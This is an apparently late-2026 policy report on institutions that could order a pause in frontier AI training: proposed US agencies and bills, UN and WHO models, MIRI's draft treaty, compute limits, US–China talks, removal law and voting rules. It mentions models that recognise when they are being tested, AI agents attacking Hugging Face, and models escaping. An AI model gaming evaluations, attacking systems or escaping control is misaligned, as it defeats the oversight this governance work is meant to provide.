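Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposed a new agency with five members, including a chair. A group would deliberate more than a single head and bring in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose fines. Sunstein was unsure whether it should also license AI companies or be funded by them, and he called all his suggestions "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative".

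His most relevant suggestion is a power to issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". The word "or" would let the commission act against a catastrophic danger that was still some way off. In American administrative law, an order generally decides a particular party's case, while a rule can apply to a whole class of companies. The commission could therefore use one emergency rule to make every frontier developer stop training, without building a separate case against each.

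Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which takes months. They can skip this step for good cause, but Sunstein thinks Congress should grant the emergency power explicitly. He would "probably" let courts review its use. A court might still ask why one company's failure justified stopping the rest, as Judge Feldman did about the drilling moratorium.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and the new Congress

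The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Developers could not deploy unreleased systems either. The bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

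Congress itself would declare this pause, so no agency would need to find a particular model dangerous. Its length would depend on how quickly the president and the Senate filled the department's posts and its staff wrote the rules. Afterwards, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

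Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, but no bill introduced since seems to give an agency the power to block training. Lieu is drafting a second bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not published its text a week later. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a power to block deployment in that sense would not cover internal use.

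Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for safety rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Lau and colleagues calculate that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has opposed compulsory licensing.

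| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | How a company could appeal | Could one decision stop every developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government, after outside tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | No, it concerns one model's release |
| Amodei, November | A qualified agency, possibly CAISSI | Unacceptable risk, or a threshold passed without safeguards | A defined administrative process | No, but one threshold could stop each in turn |
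| Lieu | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court | No, the order goes to the company concerned |
| Sunstein | A five-member commission | An imminent or catastrophic threat | Probably the courts | Yes, through an emergency rule |
| Sanders and Casar | Congress, then a new department | Nothing about a particular model | A constitutional challenge to the pause | Yes, when the law takes effect |

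### Objections to an agency with this power

Many critics doubt that officials could judge frontier models. CAISSI's budget is already small, and writing thresholds for every major danger would be much harder than running its present tests. More money would help, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a market of private assessors. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more fundamentally, that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. If they are right, an agency needs a rule for what to do when it cannot determine those dangers. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop all developers in the meantime, while Lieu's would let them continue until something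 went wrong.

Supporters and opponents of regulation both worry about delay. Amodei complained in June that AI can change completely in the years Congress may take to pass a law. An agency could act faster, but if it had to hold a hearing before each blocking order, a company might finish training before the agency ruled. Lieu's procedure avoids this by making the company obey first and appeal afterwards. Developers worry about losing time. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day waiting period could take up most of a company's lead. But a waiting period that applies to all of them leaves the gaps roughly unchanged.

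An agency could also misuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He overlooked the protections in Amodei's June plan, but those were only a line in an essay. Lieu's bill has more specific protections, including a report to Congress after every order. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission but doubts that Congress has the power to create one, so he suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce the promise. The opposite abuse is at least as likely under the present administration, since a president who wanted faster AI development could discourage the agency from acting.

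American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Freedom Bunker cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails GPT-6 Astra by only 0.6 points on one index, though a single index may miss larger differences. Amodei answers that the United States can protect its lead with stricter export controls. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and make it harder to train Chinese models on the answers of American ones.

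He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If a waiting period delayed each American generation by 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, three generations would use up a nine-month lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could keep working during the wait and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have to wait for them too. A single 90-day pause would use up at most a third of that lead, so the argument about China is stronger against a permanent waiting period than against an occasional emergency pause.

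## International scientific panels and treaty bodies

Neither an American nor a Chinese agency could stop developers in the other country. A pause covering both would need a declaration that both governments took seriously. The United Nations already has an international panel of scientists, who might seem the right people to make it, but the panel's mandate, for good reasons, keeps it from telling governments what to do.

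### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel includes two American and two Chinese members. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society and serve until February 2029. According to CADE, a digital-policy project, they act in a personal capacity, independently of their employers and governments.

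The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel's job is to record what scientists agree and disagree about. *AI explained*, from the UN Regional Information Centre (UNRIC), calls the role "scientific rather than regulatory".

The panel published that report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva five days later. It covers much more than catastrophic risk, including jobs, farming, human rights and child safety. According to the United Nations (2026), the report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the panel can publish short briefs on new developments before then. The call for action at the launch came from Guterres, who told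 governments "do not wait", as Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports.

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, and it deals only with the risks of general-purpose AI. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on it, but the writers had the final say over its content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

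The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Its 2026 edition warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, a problem that may also have affected AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. A pause authority would have to choose between acting early and waiting, whereas the report only has to describe the dilemma.

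Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. He also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A government that disliked a finding could use his signature to question the panel's neutrality.

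### The argument for leaving the decision to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the model for a scientific body that does not prescribe policy. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, but the scientists can reject wording that misstates the evidence. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. It did not say that governments should aim for 1.5°C, or which of them should cut emissions first. An oil-exporting country could therefore accept the finding without promising to produce less oil.

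If the IPCC issued instructions, governments that opposed them would have a much stronger motive to attack the science. An AI panel that called for a halt would also have to weigh the danger against lost income and military risk, and computer scientists have no special authority on either. Experts may not want the responsibility. In 2010, engineers publicly objected when the US government appeared to say they had endorsed its drilling moratorium.

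The IPCC's neutrality has not always protected it from political opposition. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. Even governments that accept the panel's findings often fail to act on them.

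As a possible compromise, a law or treaty could set a factual question in advance for a scientific panel to answer, such as whether any model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The panel would not recommend a pause, but a "yes" would start one. Governments and companies would therefore argue over the answer as fiercely as over the pause itself. The IPCC can stay neutral partly because its reports don't automatically trigger any action.

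Speed is a more practical problem. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. The UN panel is much faster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the panel published its first report, and the panel's next full assessment won't come out until 2027. To respond to an emergency in time, the panel would have to use its short briefs.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

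The World Health Organization (WHO) can act within days. The International Health Regulations, a treaty covering almost every country, let the WHO's director-general declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general decides after asking a committee of outside experts for advice. The director-general can therefore act even if the committee is divided, and one named official is accountable for the decision.

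The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed several hundred cases and travellers had carried the virus to a few other countries. The members were split almost evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early, partly because the procedure allowed only a yes or a no, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. It advised against a declaration for the moment but asked to meet again within days. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus followed that advice.

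By 30 January China had confirmed 7,711 cases, and 18 other countries had 83 between them. More importantly, the virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. The committee now recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

The first decision was defensible given how little the experts knew. They set an early date to reconsider, and changed their minds when new evidence came in. But an independent review in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. An AI panel that was split on whether a model could escape might also wait a week for clearer results, and that delay could matter a great deal if the model had already escaped. A director-general can act without the committee's support, as Tedros did in July 2022 when he declared an emergency over mpox although nine members were against it and six in favour.

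A declaration obliges governments to do little. The treaty already requires them to tell the WHO about a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. After a declaration, the director-general issues non-binding temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. In January 2020 the committee advised against travel restrictions, and many countries imposed them anyway. Countries that do this must give the WHO their reasons, but face no penalty if they refuse. The 2021 review criticised governments' response to the declaration more than the eight-day delay. It called February 2020 a "lost month" because most governments waited to see what would happen.

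An AI emergency declaration on this model would be advisory, though unusually prominent. It might still create the common knowledge that companies need in the assurance game. It could stop a company that wanted to continue only if governments had already passed laws making the declaration binding domestically. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, seems unlikely to give an international official that much influence over its companies.

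### Why one country's pause is not enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and its governance team has drafted a treaty to prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

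Six months would leave room for a short emergency pause, but not for the halt that MIRI wants, which could last decades.

A developer might also move its work abroad. It could train a model there without owning a data centre, as Chinese companies have done by renting computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department restricted such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An American pause order would therefore have to cover American companies wherever they trained models, not just data centres in the United States. Even then, researchers could leave for a foreign company that was free to continue.

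Verification is even harder, because an American agency has no right to inspect a data centre in China. It also can't fine the Chinese government, but each country can end its own pause if it discovers that the other has cheated.

This threat can deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where both sides get 4 if they pause together and 2 if both continue, while a side that continues alone gets 5. Suppose two countries agree to pause for 12 months, but one secretly continues, and the other finds out after *m* months and resumes. The cheating country's average payoff over the year is (5*m* + 2(12 − *m*))/12, or 2 + *m*/4. If inspectors discover the cheating in less than eight months, the country averages less than the 4 it would have got by pausing.

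These payoffs are invented, and they assume the honest country can catch up once it resumes development. If a few months of developing alone would give the cheating country a permanent lead, inspectors would have to find the breach almost immediately.

### A pause button built on computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computing power. It favors this trigger over a failed evaluation because evaluations can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a regulator can apply the limit before the model exists.

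Computing power is a poor measure of a particular model's abilities, and developers need less of it every year to reach the same ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene experts to revise the limit on computing power. They reject evaluations as the trigger but would use broad evaluations to adjust the limit. If a new model matched an older one's scores with half the computing power, the experts might halve the limit.

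They want three kinds of control to work together:

- *Hardware.* Chips could count their operations and stop at a maximum, or stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licence.
- *Tracing.* A global register would record where chips went, and sellers would have to check who their customers were.
- *Law.* Governments would limit exports and production.

The paper compares its proposed system with taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers enforce them by withholding tax from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. Similarly, a government would set a computing limit, chips or their sellers would enforce it, and inspectors would look for breaches. Without inspections, companies could evade the limit unnoticed.

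Licensed chips would make a pause much easier to order, because an authority could decline to renew the licences, but the chips could keep running until their existing licences expired. Proposals often mention clusters that perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At full speed, such a cluster reaches the limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If its licence had 30 days left when the pause began, it could perform about 26 times the limit before the licence expired.

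Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware is not ready. They give more detail on how to stop the chips than on who should decide to stop them. In their proposal, experts would revise the limit and "policymakers" would trigger the stop.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day. The council would appoint the director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time.

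The rules depend on how much computing power a company wants to use:

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |

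The treaty's ban on training starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the permitted compute. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training everywhere on the day it took effect, without anyone first finding a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

#### Who could change the limits or order a pause

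The technical body normally proposes changes to the limits, and either the American or the Chinese government can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change a limit at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A director-general could lower the ban's threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations and, on the same day, stop every large training run still permitted in the member countries.

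The technical body could also pause one run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and it would decide when they could resume. This is close to a pause authority in this report's sense, except that the treaty would already have stopped the frontier developers' largest runs.

Under the draft, either country's inspectors can keep a run from starting, but each government can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let a government cancel an order to pause a run that its own developer had already begun.

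#### Inspection and enforcement

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would monitor the chips in use and track new ones from the factory.

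Inspectors must watch larger clusters more closely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the ban applies. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the ban threshold in under three hours. Occasional visits would be useless there, so the draft puts inspectors on site and would eventually have chips report their own use. Scher and colleagues think such chips are probably two to five years away.

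Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which the Executive Council would approve when somebody suspected a breach. The draft borrows these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested none in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse one another formally even when a treaty lets them.

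Members would punish violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project using "other means at their disposal", which presumably could include sabotage or force. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members.

#### The main objections

Many people will find the treaty far too restrictive. It also limits research, because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on computing power. According to the paper, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what now takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Inspectors would therefore have to check what scientists were working on as well as how chips were being used. The paper acknowledges that the plan would cost industry money, risk leaking secrets, give up America's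 lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a short pause would remove most of it, has little reason to accept the same drawbacks.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may also have come too late to concentrate on training. They write that if existing models can already do much of the work of AI research, governments must also control how people use those models. METR found that AI research done by AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the draft's focus on training already leaves a serious gap.

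### What the United States and China have agreed

The treaty would require the two governments to trust each other enough to allow inspectors into their most valuable data centres. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces US-China talks on AI back to 2023. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as an academic question and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest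 in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions a pause, inspections or a limit on training.

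The channel could still help with a pause, though it would carry only what each government chose to send. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Either government could also use the channel to warn the other of a danger that the other's developers' models might share, much as a developer would notify its rivals under Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

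The channel still lacked several parts in the autumn. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share and probably assign technical staff to the job. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

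*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the plans in November. He said that the United States and China were establishing a channel for the dialogue, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would help any later pause authority, because both governments would find it harder to dismiss a result from a test they had agreed on.

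Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* reports, citing Chinese state media, that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese government's account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip restrictions and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, a position that is difficult to reconcile with a joint pause.

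In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how even the military agreement would work. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was operating or said what would count as an incident.

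## Who would sit on the body and how it would vote

A pause authority would need a way to choose its members, whether Congress, the industry or a group of governments set it up, but few proposals go into much detail. Hassabis, for example, did not specify how long his board's members would serve, who could dismiss them or how many votes a slowdown would need.

| Body | Who appoints | Who sits | Term | Who can remove members | Who pays |
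|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | 60 experts, none employed by an AI provider | Two years, renewable | AI Office, for breaking the rules | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | 40 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society | Three years | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably companies | Not specified | Not specified | Mostly AI companies |
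| Sunstein's commission | Not specified | Five members, including a chair | Not specified | Probably the president, at will | Possibly AI companies |
| MIRI's treaty body | Executive Council | One director-general | Four years, renewable once | Executive Council, at any time | Unclear |
| US Federal Trade Commission | President, with the Senate's consent | Five commissioners, at most three from one party | Seven years | President, at will since June 2026 | Congress, partly from fees |
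| US Federal Reserve Board | President, with the Senate's consent | Seven governors | 14 years | President, only for cause | Its own earnings |

The table omits Britain's AISI and the US government's testing centre because they are offices within government departments, with staff instead of voting members. The auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be a private organisation that developers hire, so it would presumably choose its own leaders.

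Company representatives would understand the test results, but their votes would probably depend on whether their company was ahead or behind. Hassabis suggested an independent majority to Axios, but even that may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, where members who represent the public can acquire new interests and gradually change the board's priorities. Government members would bring access to secret information, but also their government's wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

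### The shortage of people without ties

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Hatheway, who wants a network of independent research institutes, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. The PhD figure covers new graduates, so it is only a rough guide to how many experienced researchers remain independent.

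A body should be able to fill five seats, or even 60, as the European Commission did, mostly with academics. Hiring staff who have recently worked with frontier models is harder, because companies pay them more than governments do. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for years of public service, as US intelligence agencies already do to compete with private salaries. They would also let companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, which seems safe enough if the engineers have no part in deciding what counts as a pass.

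Conflict-of-interest rules can make the remaining ties less harmful:

- *Disclosure* means publishing members' financial and personal ties, as the EU panel does. Outsiders can then distrust a suspicious vote, but the vote still counts.
- *Divestment* means selling shares in the companies concerned. It does not remove a member's hope of a job at one of them.
- *Recusal* means sitting out a vote because of a conflict. It works well if the body is judging one company, but a joint pause affects every developer, so a member with ties to any of them would have to sit out.
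- *Cooling-off rules* ban members from working for a developer for some time before or after they serve. A ban beforehand excludes the people with the most current knowledge. A ban afterwards keeps members from voting with their next employer in mind, but may put off good candidates unless the body pays them while they wait.

Divestment became more important in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, but a member who knew about a pause in advance could make money by trading on it. The rise also suggests that shareholders do not always lose from a pause, so the rules should cover members with a motive to call one as well as those with a motive to oppose one.

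None of these rules can deal with strong opinions. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI or building it may have no financial conflict and still have decided how to vote before seeing the evidence.

### What the president can do to members

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. A 1935 precedent had let Congress limit the grounds for dismissal to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Rebecca Slaughter sued after President Trump fired her and the commission's other Democrat in March 2025 because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

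The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use it must answer to him. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, or sues them in federal court. An American agency that ordered developers to pause would have to do at least one of these things, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any commission that uses such power from being removed this way.

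On the same day, the court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve Board while she challenged her dismissal. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the president had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. The court also upheld the law that protects the board's members, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were free from full presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that the justices might look for similar early precedents before protecting other officials. An AI commission would struggle to find an early precedent of this kind.

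Scientists who only investigate and report might be easier to protect. The majority in *Slaughter* noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But the scientists might lose this protection if their finding automatically started a pause. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the comptroller general, whom only Congress could remove, determine budget cuts that the president then had to order. The Court held that this was executive power and that an official under Congress's control could not use it. A panel whose finding obliged companies to stop training would be in a similar position.

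Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can require Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes, which could give the minority party a say. However, a president who opposed a pause could fire enough members to deny the agency a quorum and prevent a vote. If developers instead needed the agency's permission for each large training run, firing those members would block new runs, because the agency could not approve them without a quorum.

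Anthropic's draft bill would leave the final decision to a federal judge, whom no president can dismiss. But as Baker Botts explains, only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to act, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The judge could therefore stop the department from halting a model without good reason, but could not act if the president told the department to do nothing.

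Technical staff may not be safe from presidential control either. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, said that *Slaughter* could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though the court did not decide that point.

### Accountability and insulation

The majority in *Slaughter* also defended presidential control on democratic grounds. If officials use their power badly, the public should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out. This argument is strong for a pause because a pause could cost companies billions of dollars and affect a country's military position. Trump takes presidential responsibility much further. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

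The case for insulation is strongest when a decision has immediate harms and uncertain later benefits. Central banks are commonly kept independent for this reason, since a president facing an election may want lower interest rates whatever they do to prices later. A president would have a similar motive to put off a pause, because voters would notice falling investment at once but would not see the accident that the pause prevented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, defended agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission as places where Congress wanted nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge to guide decisions.

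The people who gather the evidence should be insulated from politics, but whoever judges whether it justifies a pause should be politically accountable. Congress could try to protect the scientists who run the tests, then give their finding to an official the president can fire at will. That official would have to accept or reject it within a few days and explain why. The president could still refuse to order a pause, but he would have to do so publicly.

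### How five members might vote

Suppose a body has five members who each judge whether a model is dangerous. Each member has a 10% chance of calling a safe model dangerous and a 30% chance of calling a dangerous model safe. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

Suppose the body has five members who judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there and a 30% chance of missing a real one. If a pause needs three votes, the chance of a false alarm is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.9%. The same calculation with 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.1 and 0.9 gives a 16% chance of missing a real danger. If any one member can trigger a pause, the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, but the chance that all five miss a real danger is only 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%.

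| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to pause unnecessarily. Suppose the body examines 100 models and five are dangerous. Requiring two votes for a pause instead of three causes about 6.9 more false alarms and catches about 0.66 more dangerous models. That is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than about ten times as bad as a needless pause. Requiring only one vote causes another 31 false alarms and catches only 0.14 more dangerous models, so a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. Someone who fears human extinction might accept that tradeoff, but governments would probably stop listening to a body that raised 39 false alarms.

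If two of the five members recuse themselves because of conflicts and the body still needs three votes, all three remaining members must agree, and the chance of missing a danger rises from 16% to 66%. The body could avoid most of this increase by appointing substitutes or by requiring only a majority of the members who can vote. Under the majority rule, two of the three votes would be enough, and the body would miss about 22% of dangers.

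#### When everyone reads the same report

The members will not make independent mistakes if they all rely on the same evidence from the company. Suppose that in one-fifth of the dangerous cases, the company's report lacks the crucial result, perhaps because nobody ran the right test, and all five members miss the danger. In the other cases, each member independently misses it 12.5% of the time, so the individual miss rate is still 30%.

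If three votes are needed, the body now misses 21% of real dangers instead of 16%. If one vote is enough, the miss rate rises from 0.2% to 20%. Even a panel of 60 could not get below 20%, since none of its members would have seen the missing result. A badly designed test can similarly cause false alarms by making a safe model look dangerous to every member.

Members therefore need different sources of evidence, such as an outside evaluator's tests, company computing records and reports from employees. They could also write down their own judgements before meeting, so that one confident speaker does not decide the matter for all five. The EU panel's confidentiality rules could make shared mistakes more likely, because most members may have to rely on the same short account of a company's secret documents.

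### What would make a pause legitimate

Some people would lose money if the body called a pause, and others would face the danger if it did not. Both groups would sometimes have to accept decisions they thought were wrong, and good voting rules alone would not persuade them to do so.

Developers would have more reason to accept a pause if a legislature had given the body its power in advance and defined which dangers and activities that power covered. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department relied on an export law, so lawyers argued over whether the department had the authority to act as well as over the danger.

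The body would also have to publish the vote count, any dissenting opinions, and its reasons, leaving out details that might help an attacker. If the Interior Department had done this in 2010, nobody would have thought the engineers it consulted supported the drilling moratorium.

A developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court or another outside body, but only after it has paused. It should be able to argue that the danger does not exist or that its own model does not share it. People who wanted a pause would probably have no equivalent appeal in the United States, where courts seldom force an agency to use a discretionary power.

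An automatic end date, like the one on the WHO's emergency recommendations, would keep a temporary pause from becoming permanent through neglect. But every renewal vote is another chance to make a mistake. If a danger lasted through three renewals and the five members voted afresh each time under the three-vote rule, they would have a 41% chance of ending the pause too early. Requiring only two votes to renew would reduce that to 9%. Real members would remember their earlier votes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

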